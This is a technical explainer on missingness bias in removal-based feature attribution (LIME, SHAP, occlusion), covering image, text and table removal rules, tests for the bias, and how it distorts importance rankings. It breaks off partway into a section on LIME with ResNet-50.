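# Missingness bias and training models to handle removed inputs

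## What it means to remove an input from a classifier

A classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes such as "tumor" and "healthy". Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction by scoring how much each part of the input, such as an image patch, a word or a table column, influenced it. Many of these methods remove a part, run the classifier again and measure how much the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counted 26 published methods that work this way, including LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used.

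Most classifiers learn only from complete inputs, so removing part of an input can shift their output for reasons unrelated to what that part contained. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give an example from brain imaging. Their fine-tuned image classifier correctly labeled a complete scan "tumor". When they blacked out patches that have no bearing on the diagnosis, the output changed to "healthy", even though the tumor was still visible. Anyone who scores patches by removal would wrongly conclude that the blacked-out patches contained the evidence for the tumor.

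### Removal rules

A feature is any part of the input that an experimenter can keep or remove. Most classifiers compute their output from a full set of features, so removing one requires a removal rule, which overwrites or deletes the feature in a way meant to represent its absence. The result is a masked input, and its removal rate is the share of features removed.

Whether an input can have a real gap depends on the design of the model. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) explains that a convolutional network slides filters across the whole pixel grid, so every position must hold some value. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each tagged with its position. The set can have any size, so a patch can be left out. The brain-scan classifier was a transformer, but the experimenters still painted patches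 black, and the model processed the black squares as part of the picture.

The usual rules for removing a region of an image are to paint it black, gray or the dataset's average color, fill it with random colors or noise, blur it, or have a generative model fill in plausible content. For text, one can delete the word, which shortens the sequence, replace it with a mask token (a special symbol that stands for a hidden word), set the vector that represents it to zero, block the model's attention to it, or average the output over substitute words that a language model proposes. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares these five text rules. For tables, one can replace the value with the column's mean, average the output over values drawn from other rows, or leave the cell empty if the model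 accepts missing values, as the tree-based classifier XGBoost does.

Jain and colleagues found no clear justification for treating any of the image rules as a good way to represent absence. Black is popular because of a rule of thumb that inputs near zero are neutral, but some brain scans already contain black patches, so black doesn't always mean that something is missing. Covert and colleagues require, at a minimum, that a removed feature's original value have no effect on the output. Blurring fails this condition because a blurred mountain is still recognizably a mountain, and Jain and colleagues could roughly make out the label of photographs they had blurred entirely. Drawing table values from other rows meets the condition but can produce combinations that no real row contains, such as a toddler's age with an adult's weight.

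### From outputs to scores

D is the set of all d features of an input x, and x_S is the part of x whose features are in a subset S of D. The value v(S) is the classifier's output when x_S is kept and the removal rule is applied to the other features. This output is usually the probability of one class, normally the class that the model predicts for the complete input. So v(D) is the ordinary output, and v(∅) is the output when all features are removed. The function v depends on the removal rule, so black patches and gray patches give two different functions, and possibly two different explanations of the same prediction.

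The simplest score for feature i is v(D) − v(D∖{i}), the drop in output when only that feature is removed. This score can miss important features when they overlap. For example, if either of two words is enough for the model to call a review negative, removing one doesn't change the output, so both words score zero. LIME and Shapley values avoid this by using v(S) for many sets S.

LIME comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works in four steps:

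1. Divide the input into features: words, or "superpixels", which are contiguous regions of similar pixels.
2. Draw random on/off patterns. The features that are on form the set S, and the removal rule takes out the others. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues grayed them out.
3. Run the classifier on every masked input and record v(S).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts v(S) from the on/off pattern, with more weight on patterns close to the complete input.

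The coefficient of each feature in the linear model is its score. In symbols, LIME looks for the numbers b₀, …, b_d that minimize

$$\sum_{S}\pi(S)\Bigl(b_0+\sum_{i\in S}b_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2+\text{penalty},$$

where π(S) is the closeness weight and the penalty keeps the explanation short. One explanation takes a lot of masked inputs: Jain and colleagues used 1,000 per image. Many of them are far from complete, too. Ribeiro and colleagues drew the number of features to keep at random from the whole range, so a typical sample has lost about half of its features.

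Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint profit among players. Here the players are features and the profit is the classifier's output. Start from the empty set, add the features one at a time in some order, and note how much v rises or falls when feature i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

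The bracket is the marginal contribution of i to the set S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two features are enough to see it work. Divide a scan into the tumor region t and everything else, b, and suppose that the probability of "tumor" takes these invented values:

| Features kept | v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| b only | 0.20 |
| t only | 0.70 |
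| t and b | 0.90 |

The features t and b can be added in two orders. If t comes first, it raises the output from 0.10 to 0.70, a contribution of 0.60. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.20 to 0.90, a contribution of 0.70. The average is φ_t = 0.65. The same steps for b give contributions of 0.10 and 0.20, so φ_b = 0.15. Shapley values always add up to v(D) − v(∅), which is 0.80 here. They also give zero to a feature that never changes the output and equal scores to features that always contribute equally.

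The formula gives every size of S, from zero to d − 1, the same total weight, 1/d. For an image of 196 patches, the one comparison that involves the complete image counts for only 1/196 of a patch's score, and the rest of the score comes from comparisons between masked images.

Computing Shapley values exactly requires v(S) for all 2^d sets, so software samples the sets instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that LIME's regression returns Shapley values if it has no penalty and uses a particular weight π(S). LIME and SHAP therefore differ in how they weight masked inputs, and both depend on the classifier giving sensible outputs for those inputs.

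### Testing an explanation

Researchers have no known correct feature scores to compare against, so they test scores by removing more features. Let T be the k features that an explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency is v(D) − v(T), the fall in the model's confidence when only the top features are kept. Lower is better, since good features should support the prediction on their own. Comprehensiveness is v(D) − v(D∖T), the fall when the top features are removed, and higher is better. In the two-feature scan with k = 1, the top feature is t, sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

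Both measures come from work on text. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) includes them in a benchmark of seven datasets and averages each over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. It also reports results for random scores, because the raw numbers depend heavily on the model and mean little alone. For a classifier of movie reviews, LIME reached a sufficiency of 0.093 and a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.330 and 0.058 for random scores. Either measure is negative when the classifier becomes more confident after losing words. The names differ between papers. Sridhar and colleagues call comprehensiveness "sensitivity", and they count a low value as good when they judge the robustness of the classifier.

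The top-k ablation test is cruder and more common for images. It removes the k highest-ranked features from each of many inputs and counts how often the predicted class changes. An explanation is better if the predictions change faster as k grows, provided that a random ranking changes them more slowly. Like sufficiency and comprehensiveness, this test runs the classifier on masked inputs, so a removal rule that distorts the outputs can corrupt both the explanation's scores and the test meant to detect errors in them.

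### Lost information and unfamiliar inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, pointed out two reasons why a model's performance can fall when features are removed. The features may have held information the model needed, or the masked input may be out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model trained on, and the model may handle it badly whatever information remains. The drop in performance alone does not show which reason applies. They argued that a fill value counts as uninformative only if the model has learned in training to treat it that way.

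Some models are trained with a symbol that can stand for a removed input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a masked-diffusion language model, which learns by predicting words hidden behind a mask token at any position in the text. For that model, the mask token has come to represent "no information at this position". Ordinary language models, which produce text from left to right, have no such trained symbol, so a zero vector or a padding token is an unfamiliar input to them.

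One can write the two reasons as two terms. Let m(S) be the average output of the same classifier over all complete inputs that share the features x_S. This is the output one would expect from knowing x_S and nothing else about the input. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values by this average, and Covert and colleagues argue that it is the only way of removing features that agrees with the axioms of probability. Adding and subtracting it gives

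$$v(D)-v(S)=\underbrace{[v(D)-m(S)]}_{\text{lost information}}+\underbrace{[m(S)-v(S)]}_{\text{effect of the removal rule}}$$

Missingness bias is systematic error of the second kind: error in the model's output that the removal rule itself causes, as opposed to change that follows from the loss of information. "Systematic" means that the errors lean in one direction over many inputs and do not cancel out. The brain-scan classifier qualifies, because its predictions drift toward "healthy" across masked scans in general, an effect whose size is the business of the tests in the next section. (Lundberg and Lee also use the word "missingness", but for something else, the requirement that a feature absent from the original input gets a score of zero.)

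Suppose that the four values in the table for the invented scan are the correct ones, m(S), and that blacking out everything except the tumor gives an output of 0.30 instead of 0.70. Lost information then accounts for 0.20 of the fall from 0.90 to 0.30, and the blacking out itself accounts for the other 0.40. This error lowers the Shapley value of the tumor region from 0.65 to 0.45 and raises that of the background from 0.15 to 0.35. The scores still add up to 0.80, so the usual check on their sum does not reveal the error.

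Hase and colleagues object to the distinction. They say there is no ambiguity about why a single trained model's output changed, since someone replaced features and this model responds to the replacement in that way. A model trained on masked inputs would be a different model. The objection has force against any argument that relies on what a retrained model would have done, but less against the split above, since m(S) comes from the original model's outputs on complete inputs.

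Their own argument against unfamiliar inputs is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but on inputs unlike the training data, the output depends largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. They imagine a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain a prediction, one replaces the word with the mask token, so the input is always the mask token alone. Every explanation then subtracts the same number, the model's output for the mask token, which no training example influenced.

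In the dictionary case, m(∅) is easy to find because it is the average output over all the words. For images, the corresponding average can't be computed, because no collection holds thousands of scans that share one tumor pixel for pixel. To tell whether a classifier has the bias, researchers must therefore look for signs of it that lost information could not produce.

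## Testing whether a classifier misbehaves on masked inputs

The easiest test is to compare how often the classifier predicts each class before and after random features are removed from the same set of complete inputs. Random removal doesn't depend on what an input contains, so there is little reason to expect it to favor one class. If the predictions still become concentrated in a few classes, the removal rule is a likely cause.

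### Class frequencies

Jain and colleagues summarized the counts by their entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_c ln p_c, where p_c is the share of predictions that go to class c. Entropy is highest when the predictions spread evenly over the classes and zero when they all go to one class. Sridhar and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the masked frequencies p lie from the clean frequencies q:

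$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of complete scans "tumor" and half "healthy". When random patches are blacked out, it labels 10% "tumor" and 90% "healthy". The divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.16 + 0.53 = 0.37 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.325 nats, also a drop of 0.37. The divergence and the drop in entropy are equal whenever the clean frequencies are equal.

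Entropy and KL divergence can disagree badly on a lopsided dataset. If masking changes the frequencies from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9, entropy stays at 0.33, while the divergence is 1.76 nats. KL divergence is therefore the safer choice. However, it isn't symmetric. Swapping p and q in the first example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37, so values are comparable only if everyone puts the masked frequencies first, as Sridhar and colleagues do. It is also slightly above zero for any two finite samples, even two samples of complete inputs. The divergence between two random halves of the clean set gives a rough idea of that noise.

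Counting predicted classes can also mislead, because lost information can shift the counts even when the classifier has no missingness bias. Suppose 70% of scans are healthy and we remove every patch from every scan. The classifier should then give each scan a 0.7 probability of being healthy, so it always predicts "healthy". The class frequencies go from 0.7/0.3 to 1/0, a divergence of 0.36 nats.

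Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids this problem. If the masks are random, the average of the benchmark m(S) from the previous section over the whole dataset equals the average clean output at any removal rate, because m(S) is itself an average of outputs on complete inputs. In the example, the average probability of "healthy" would stay at 0.7. So any shift in the average probabilities, apart from sampling noise, must come from the removal rule. The published measurements use counts, which are most informative at moderate removal rates. When every patch is black, all masked images are identical, so the entropy of the counts is zero for any classifier.

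Neither version can detect errors that cancel out. If masking made the classifier change every "tumor" prediction to "healthy" and every "healthy" prediction to "tumor", frequencies of 0.5/0.5 would stay the same, so the divergence would be zero even though every prediction had changed.

Jain and colleagues applied the frequency test to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. They trained it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and tested it on every fifth image of the validation set, 10,000 in all. They divided each image into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. On complete images, the predictions were spread almost evenly over the classes. With a random half of the patches black, they drifted toward a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The drift makes sense because black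 squares scattered over a photograph look a lot like a crossword grid.

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, repeated the experiment on one ResNet-50, removing random patches with black, with gray, or with their own method, layer masking, which keeps the removed area out of the computation at each layer. Averaged over all removal rates, the entropy of the predictions was 2.57 with black patches, 3.29 with gray and 5.65 with layer masking. The network's weights and the share of each image removed were the same in all three cases, so lost information can't explain the gap.

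### Flipped predictions

Errors can cancel out in the frequencies, so the next step is to compare predictions input by input and count how many change. Some changes are correct, since removing the dog from a picture of a dog should change the prediction. The important measure is how quickly predictions change as unimportant patches are removed.

Jain and colleagues therefore removed patches in three orders: at random, most salient first and least salient first. They ranked the patches using a saliency map, which marks the pixels to which a network's output is most sensitive. Salient patches tend to lie in the foreground, so removing the least salient first removes the background while the object stays visible. A classifier that copes with masked inputs should keep its prediction through many removals in that order. ResNet-50's prediction flipped rapidly in all three orders, though at different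 rates. Jain and colleagues concluded that the flips were more likely caused by how patches were removed than by which patches were removed.

That inference depends on the saliency map, which they call a rough heuristic. A classifier may well use the background, such as the water around a boat, and early flips would then be legitimate. The results of Balasubramanian and Feizi are harder to explain this way. They measured the accuracy of ResNet-50 as they removed regions in the same three orders, using square patches and two kinds of superpixel. The table gives the accuracy averaged over all removal rates.

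| Regions and removal rule | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 patches, black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| SLIC superpixels, black | 0.347 | 0.200 | 0.657 |
| Quickshift superpixels, black | 0.395 | 0.124 | 0.767 |
| 16×16 patches, layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

With black square patches, removing patches at random did more damage than removing the most informative ones first. If the damage came from lost information, the order should be the opposite, as it is in the other three rows. Balasubramanian and Feizi attribute the reversal to the mask's pattern. The most informative patches are adjacent and merge into one black area, while random patches form the maze that disrupts the network's predictions.

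Flip counts can also understate the problem when a mask follows an object's outline exactly, because the mask's shape can reveal what it hides. In another experiment, Balasubramanian and Feizi covered objects with masks of their own shape. For comparison, they also cut each mask into quarters and moved the quarters to opposite corners. For classes such as sunglasses, switching from the scrambled mask to the exact one reduced ResNet-50's accuracy much less with black or gray fill than with layer masking. A black silhouette of sunglasses still looks like sunglasses, so the model can keep its prediction by recognizing the mask's shape.

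### Whether the new prediction fits the image

If masking changes a classifier's prediction, one can check whether the new class is related to what remains of the image. When half of a terrier is masked, "spaniel" is a reasonable prediction, but "crossword puzzle" shows that the classifier is responding to the mask.

To quantify this, Jain and colleagues measured the similarity between the old and new classes for every image whose prediction had changed. They used WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind, so that terriers and spaniels both come under dogs. Classes close together in this hierarchy get a high similarity score. Once they had masked 25% of the image, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely irrelevant to the input. For example, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they blacked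 out.

This result is more informative about explanations than a raw flip count, because LIME and SHAP have little to measure once the output no longer depends much on the remaining features.

A high similarity score doesn't rule out the bias, however. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that ResNet-50 often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse when they covered part of the picture with black. The score would be high because the two birds are close relatives, but the mask's color probably caused the mistake. Repeating the test with another fill color would expose this kind of error.

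### Other networks, fills and datasets

The three tests gave similar results when Jain and colleagues changed the details of the experiment:

- **Networks.** ResNet-18, Inception-v3 and VGG-16, three other convolutional networks, behaved like ResNet-50. So did a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier.
- **Fill.** The dataset's average color, one random color per image and a random color for each pixel all produced results close to those for black. Blurring produced less bias but did not remove it.
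- **Regions.** The bias appeared with patches from 14×14 to 56×56 pixels, and was weaker for very large ones. It also appeared when they blacked out 50 superpixels in images that had more than 130.
- **Datasets.** On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes that they enlarged to ImageNet size, ResNet-50 again changed its predictions quickly as random patches disappeared.

Jain and colleagues also tried a more realistic task on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn boxes around 80 kinds of object. The networks list every kind of object in each picture. The researchers took the 21,634 validation images that contain people, blacked out the people except where they fell inside another object's box, and compared the lists of other objects before and after. ResNet-50 was more likely to change its list of the other objects than a vision transformer that skipped the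 removed patches. The transformer also did better in the ImageNet tests.

These results all come from networks trained only on complete images. Jain and colleagues augmented their training data only with random crops and mirror images. Balasubramanian and Feizi also tested a ResNet-50 whose training data included images with gray areas, and masking did much less damage. Such training is common, so practitioners can learn little from a model's architecture about whether it has the bias, and they need to test the trained model itself.

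### A statistical test on the network's internal values

Predictions can look normal even when a network processes an input unusually. *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for image classifiers that compares the network's internal values on a new input with those on familiar ones. The test is called MaSF, after its three steps, Max-Simes-Fisher. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) adapted it to masked text.

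The null hypothesis is that the new input comes from the same distribution as a set of reference inputs. The result is a p-value, the probability of getting internal values at least this unusual if the null hypothesis is true. Madsen and colleagues ran the test on RoBERTa, a language model that learned by filling in hidden words, after fine-tuning it as a classifier. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the reference inputs and record its internal values at every layer. Each value occurs once per token, so keep only its maximum over the text.
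2. Do the same for the new input. A maximum that is higher or lower than almost all the reference maxima gets a small p-value.
3. Within each layer, combine the n p-values by Simes's method: sort them, multiply the i-th smallest by n/i, and keep the smallest product.
4. Compare each layer's result with the results for the reference inputs, which gives one p-value per layer.
5. Combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of their p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. A last comparison with the reference inputs turns this number into a single p-value.

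Of the two ways of combining p-values, Simes's method is better at finding one very unusual value, while Fisher's is better at finding many that are slightly unusual. For p-values of 0.01, 0.4 and 0.6, Simes's method gives 0.03 and Fisher's gives about 0.06, if the values are independent. If all three are 0.1, Simes's method gives 0.1 and Fisher's gives 0.03.

A small p-value is evidence that the masked input is out-of-distribution. At a threshold of 5%, the test wrongly flags about one in 20 in-distribution inputs, and Haroush and colleagues prove an error guarantee of this kind for reference inputs that were not used in training. A large p-value does not show that the input is in-distribution, because the test starts by assuming that it is. The test can also miss real differences because it pools so many values. In Simes's method, a lone p-value of 0.001 among ten becomes 0.01, which is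 still below the threshold, but among 1,000 it becomes 1. Madsen and colleagues accept that no statistical test can prove that inputs are in-distribution, and recommend checking in several ways.

One of Madsen and colleagues' checks is simple to run on any text classifier. They masked every word, so the model could use only the length of the text. A classifier should still do at least as well as always predicting the most common class, but RoBERTa did worse after ordinary fine-tuning on complete texts. It had seen mask tokens in its original training, but such models are typically trained with only 12% or 15% of the words masked. Madsen and colleagues also think that fine-tuning on complete texts is likely to make a model forget what the token means.

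They then ran MaSF on 16 datasets, masking more and more words in the order ranked by various explanation methods. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with masked fine-tuning, in which half of the examples in each training batch have a random share of their words masked. The masked texts passed consistently only after masked fine-tuning. The test setup partly explains this result, because the reference texts for that model also contained random masks. But the tested masks followed the explanation methods' rankings, so they could still have differed enough from random masks to fail.

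Results on two datasets show why MaSF should be paired with a performance check. For BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the results did not fit the general pattern. Madsen and colleagues suspect that its 7,542 training examples were too few to make the ordinary model forget the mask token completely. For bAbI-2, a set of artificial reasoning problems, MaSF flagged fully masked texts even after masked fine-tuning, although the model performed as it should on them. They attribute this to the reference set, which contained very few texts with nearly every word masked because its removal rates were spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

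### Measurements on newer models

The most recent direct measurements are from Sridhar and colleagues (March 2026). They used the KL divergence to measure the bias in three kinds of model: a vision transformer on three sets of medical images, the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of medical exam questions, and XGBoost on three medical tables. To remove inputs, they blacked out image patches, replaced words with a made-up placeholder, and replaced table values with the column's mean. The bias also appeared outside images, and in their experience its severity depends strongly on the removal rate.

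Their brain scan experiment also includes a check that needs no saliency map. Predictions still drifted toward "healthy" when the experimenters left the center of the scan unmasked, where a tumor is most likely to be. Hiding the tumor therefore probably doesn't explain the drift.

Llama-3.1 dates from 2024, and direct measurements on the vision-language models of 2026, which answer questions about images, are hard to find. Researchers still use the same removal rules on these models. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) evaluates explanations of such models by blurring image regions in up to 20 steps, from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and rerunning the model after each step. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that blurring is milder than black patches, but they tested much older networks.

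*RECAP* (2026) includes a robustness test similar to the frequency and flip tests. It divides the image into a 14×14 grid, replaces a random 10% or 30% of the cells with gray, and checks the model's answers. Its stated purpose is to find out whether the model relies on specific regions. A drop in performance would not show this, since the gray squares themselves could cause the drop. Stable answers would suggest that the model handles removal rates of up to 30%, but LIME typically removes about half of the features.

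Some researchers who work with text assume that masking doesn't cause missingness bias. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) replaces words with a written-out mask symbol and describes this as introducing no out-of-distribution artifacts. RoBERTa's failure after ordinary fine-tuning is a reason to doubt that. RoBERTa had seen mask tokens in its original training, and ordinary left-to-right language models have not.

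Testing a current model is not difficult if its answers come from a fixed list, such as the answer letters of multiple-choice questions, which can serve as classes. If masking random words makes the model choose "C" much more often and raises its average probability for "C", the content of the questions is unlikely to be the reason. The frequency, flip and similarity tests need only the model's answers, so they work on models available only through a company's interface. MaSF requires access to internal values, so it can't be used on those models.

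### Which results should worry a practitioner

The tests are only informative if they use the same removal rule, type of region and removal rates as the explanation method. In the table above, one network with one fill color had an average accuracy of 0.181 when random square patches were removed and 0.395 when random Quickshift superpixels were removed. Passing a test at 10% removal is weak evidence that a classifier will behave well under LIME, which usually removes much more of the image. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) proposes a score for how reliable a model remains under each removal rule and checks the approach on 40 rules.

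Some changes in prediction are harmless. Predictions will flip when most of an input is gone, and they may well move to a related class or to the most common one. There is no agreed KL divergence threshold for deciding whether a model is usable, and a divergence of 0.36 nats can arise without any bias, as in the example where 70% of the scans are healthy. If a MaSF rejection is the only symptom, the reference set is the first thing to check.

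The most serious warning sign is that removing random regions does more damage than removing the most important regions first, since removing important information would normally do more damage. It is nearly as serious if the average probabilities shift toward one class by much more than they differ between two halves of the clean data, or if the new predictions are unrelated to what remains of the input, especially if they change with the fill color. Anyone who sees one of these signs at the removal rates that LIME or SHAP will use should not trust the resulting scores until the model or the removal rule has changed.

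## How the misbehaviour distorts importance scores

Importance scores can rank features in the right order even when the classifier fails several of the tests in the previous section. Suppose blacking out patches lowers the output for "tumor" by the same extra amount whichever patches are chosen. All the scores will be wrong, but the most important patch will still come first. The accuracy of the ranking depends on whether the bias varies between features and whether the scores are computed from probabilities or from the raw outputs (logits) behind them.

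### When bias changes the ranking

One can write the output on a masked input as

$$v(S)=m(S)+b(S).$$

Here m(S) is the benchmark from the first section, the classifier's average output over all complete inputs that share the features x_S. The bias b(S) is what the removal rule adds to m(S). The complete input has nothing removed, so b(D) = 0.

The following derivation does not come from a published paper. Shapley values are weighted averages of differences in v, so the Shapley value of a sum is the sum of the Shapley values. The observed score of feature i is therefore φ_i(m) + φ_i(b), the correct score plus the Shapley value of the bias.

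Now suppose that the bias depends only on the number of missing features, r, so that b(S) = g(r) and g(0) = 0. Putting a feature back changes the bias from g(r) to g(r − 1), whichever feature it is. Every set size has a total weight of 1/d, so

$$\phi_i(b)=\frac1d\sum_{r=1}^{d}\bigl[g(r-1)-g(r)\bigr]=-\frac{g(d)}{d}.$$

Everything cancels except the bias of the fully masked input, which the formula splits equally among the features. Shifting every score by the same amount preserves their order but can change their order by absolute size. If the correct scores are 0.3 and −0.4 and each gains 0.2, they become 0.5 and −0.2, so the feature with the larger effect seems to have the smaller one.

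For bias of any kind, the lead of feature i over feature j is

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

The weights add up to 1, so the lead is a weighted average of how much better it is to keep i than j alongside the same other features. Bias reverses the order if the average of b(S∪{j}) − b(S∪{i}), with the same weights, is larger than i's true lead. For this to happen, bias must lower the output more, on average, when j is removed than when i is removed.

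The two-feature scan from the first section can serve as a check, this time with logits. A logit is the unbounded number that a network computes for a class before converting its outputs into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), is enough. The second column of the table treats the logits of the invented probabilities as correct. In the third column, the logit falls by 1.0 if one feature is missing and by 3.0 if both are. In the fourth, it falls by 3.0 whenever the background is missing.

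| | Correct | Bias depends on the number missing | Bias depends on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, none kept | −2.2 | −5.2 | −5.2 |
| Logit, background only | −1.4 | −2.4 | −1.4 |
| Logit, tumor only | 0.8 | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Logit, both kept | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Shapley value of tumor | 3.3 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| Shapley value of background | 1.1 | 2.6 | 4.1 |

When the bias of 3.0 depends on the number of missing inputs, it adds 1.5 to each score, and the tumor stays ahead by 2.2. When the bias is tied to the background, it adds the full 3.0 to the background's score. This is more than the tumor's true lead of 2.2, so the background ranks first.

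The same reasoning also applies to simpler methods. Occlusion removes one patch at a time and records the drop in output, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as a Shapley estimate based on a single set of features. A bias that depends only on the number of missing patches adds −g(1) to every patch's score. If LIME's closeness weight also depends only on how many features are missing, its regression treats all features alike, and the bias adds the same amount to each coefficient when the regression uses all possible masks. With 1,000 random masks this is only approximately true, because some patches will happen to be missing from more of the heavily masked inputs than others.

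A drift in the predicted classes doesn't prove that an importance ranking is wrong. If the drift toward "healthy" that Sridhar and colleagues found depended only on the removal rate and was additive in the logit, Shapley values computed on logits would still rank the patches correctly.

### Probabilities and class flips

Most explanations use probabilities, where the guarantee fails because the same fall in the logit lowers a probability of 0.5 a lot but barely changes one of 0.99. With two features and two classes, the features still keep their order, because the difference between their scores is v({i}) − v({j}) and both logits move by the same amount. With three features, the order can change.

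Suppose the correct logits are 1.0 when only feature A is kept, −0.5 for B alone, 2.0 for A with C, and 3.0 for B with C. In probabilities, A leads B by ½[(0.73 − 0.38) + (0.88 − 0.95)] = 0.14. If the removal rule lowers the logit by 2 when one feature is missing and by 4 when two are, the lead becomes ½[(0.05 − 0.01) + (0.50 − 0.73)] = −0.10, so B ranks above A. This happens because the bias pushes the probabilities for A alone and B alone so close to zero that the gap between them almost disappears. In logits, A leads by 0.25 with or without the bias.

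Using logits does not prevent the distortion if masking scales the outputs as well as shifting them. Suppose masking halves the logits of inputs with two missing features. A's advantage over B when each appears alone then shrinks from 1.5 to 0.75, while its disadvantage when each appears with C stays at 1.0, so B ranks first.

Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, provide evidence that scaling matters in practice. Dividing a classifier's logits by a number that depended only on the removal rate changed the ranking of table columns by Shapley value. To see which ranking was better, they deleted the top columns from each and retrained the model. On an electricity dataset, deleting the top three columns of the new ranking raised the model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the original ranking.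 A distortion can therefore harm a ranking even when it is the same for every feature.

Decker and colleagues also prove two results about calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. Poor calibration is not the same as missingness bias, since it compares outputs with the true labels and not with the classifier's own outputs on complete inputs, but masking can cause both. Their result for whole datasets measures the value of a set of features by how much it lowers the model's average loss. They split this value into three parts:

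$$\text{value of }S=\text{constant}+\text{information about the label}-\text{calibration error}.$$

The constant depends on the model's output when everything is masked. Subtracting one set's value from another's cancels the constant, so calibration error is the only unwanted part that can change how the features rank.

The result for single predictions is much weaker. With probability 1 − δ, the mean squared distance between the actual scores and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most 2C + √(8 ln(1/δ)), where C is the largest calibration error over all sets of features. At 95% confidence, the square root alone is 4.9. Shapley values of a probability lie between −1 and 1, so the mean squared distance can never exceed 4, and the theorem gives no useful limit on how far off one explanation is.

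The nonlinearity is most severe when looking only at the predicted class. Once the bias is strong enough to turn every masked scan "healthy", the prediction no longer depends on which patches are missing. The distortion also differs between classes. Removing evidence from a scan already labeled "healthy" will hardly lower that output if the removal rule pushes toward "healthy". *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) reports this kind of imbalance in classifiers of time series such as sensor readings, where the same replacement value can test explanations well for one class but be insensitive for the other. It also reports that the replacement rules with the best average results often have the largest gap between classes.

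### Why bias varies between features

In practice, removal rules rarely treat all features alike. The clearest case is a patch that already has the fill color. If a region of a scan is black and the fill is black, v(S∪{i}) equals v(S) for every set S, so the region's Shapley value is zero. With white fill, removing the same region turns it into a white square, and it may get a large score. The correct score, φ_i(m), doesn't depend on the fill, so if the two scores differ, at least one must be wrong.

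Superpixels differ in area, and hiding a large one disturbs the image more than hiding a small one. If the bias grows with the masked area, large superpixels will get inflated scores, much as the background did in the table above.

The arrangement of the mask also matters. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) masked pixels in images for VGG-16 and found that the damage came from both the isolation of the masked pixels and the information they held. It notes that the number of masked pixels, their isolation, and whether they lie on the object or the background can't be varied independently. Its results are therefore only approximate, but they agree with Balasubramanian and Feizi's finding that scattered black squares did more damage than the same number of squares in one block.

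Isolation should distort exact Shapley values little, because random masks isolate patches in the middle of an image about equally often. It affects tests of explanations more, because they remove one particular set of patches. An explanation whose top patches are scattered over the image can score better than one whose top patches form a block, even if those in the block are more important.

### LIME on a convolutional network

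Jain and colleagues tested how much these effects matter for LIME. They computed LIME scores for 196 image patches on ResNet-50, using eight fill colors. The colors were black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta, which are the combinations of red, green and blue each set to zero or maximum. The scores estimated each patch's effect on the logit of the class the network originally predicted.

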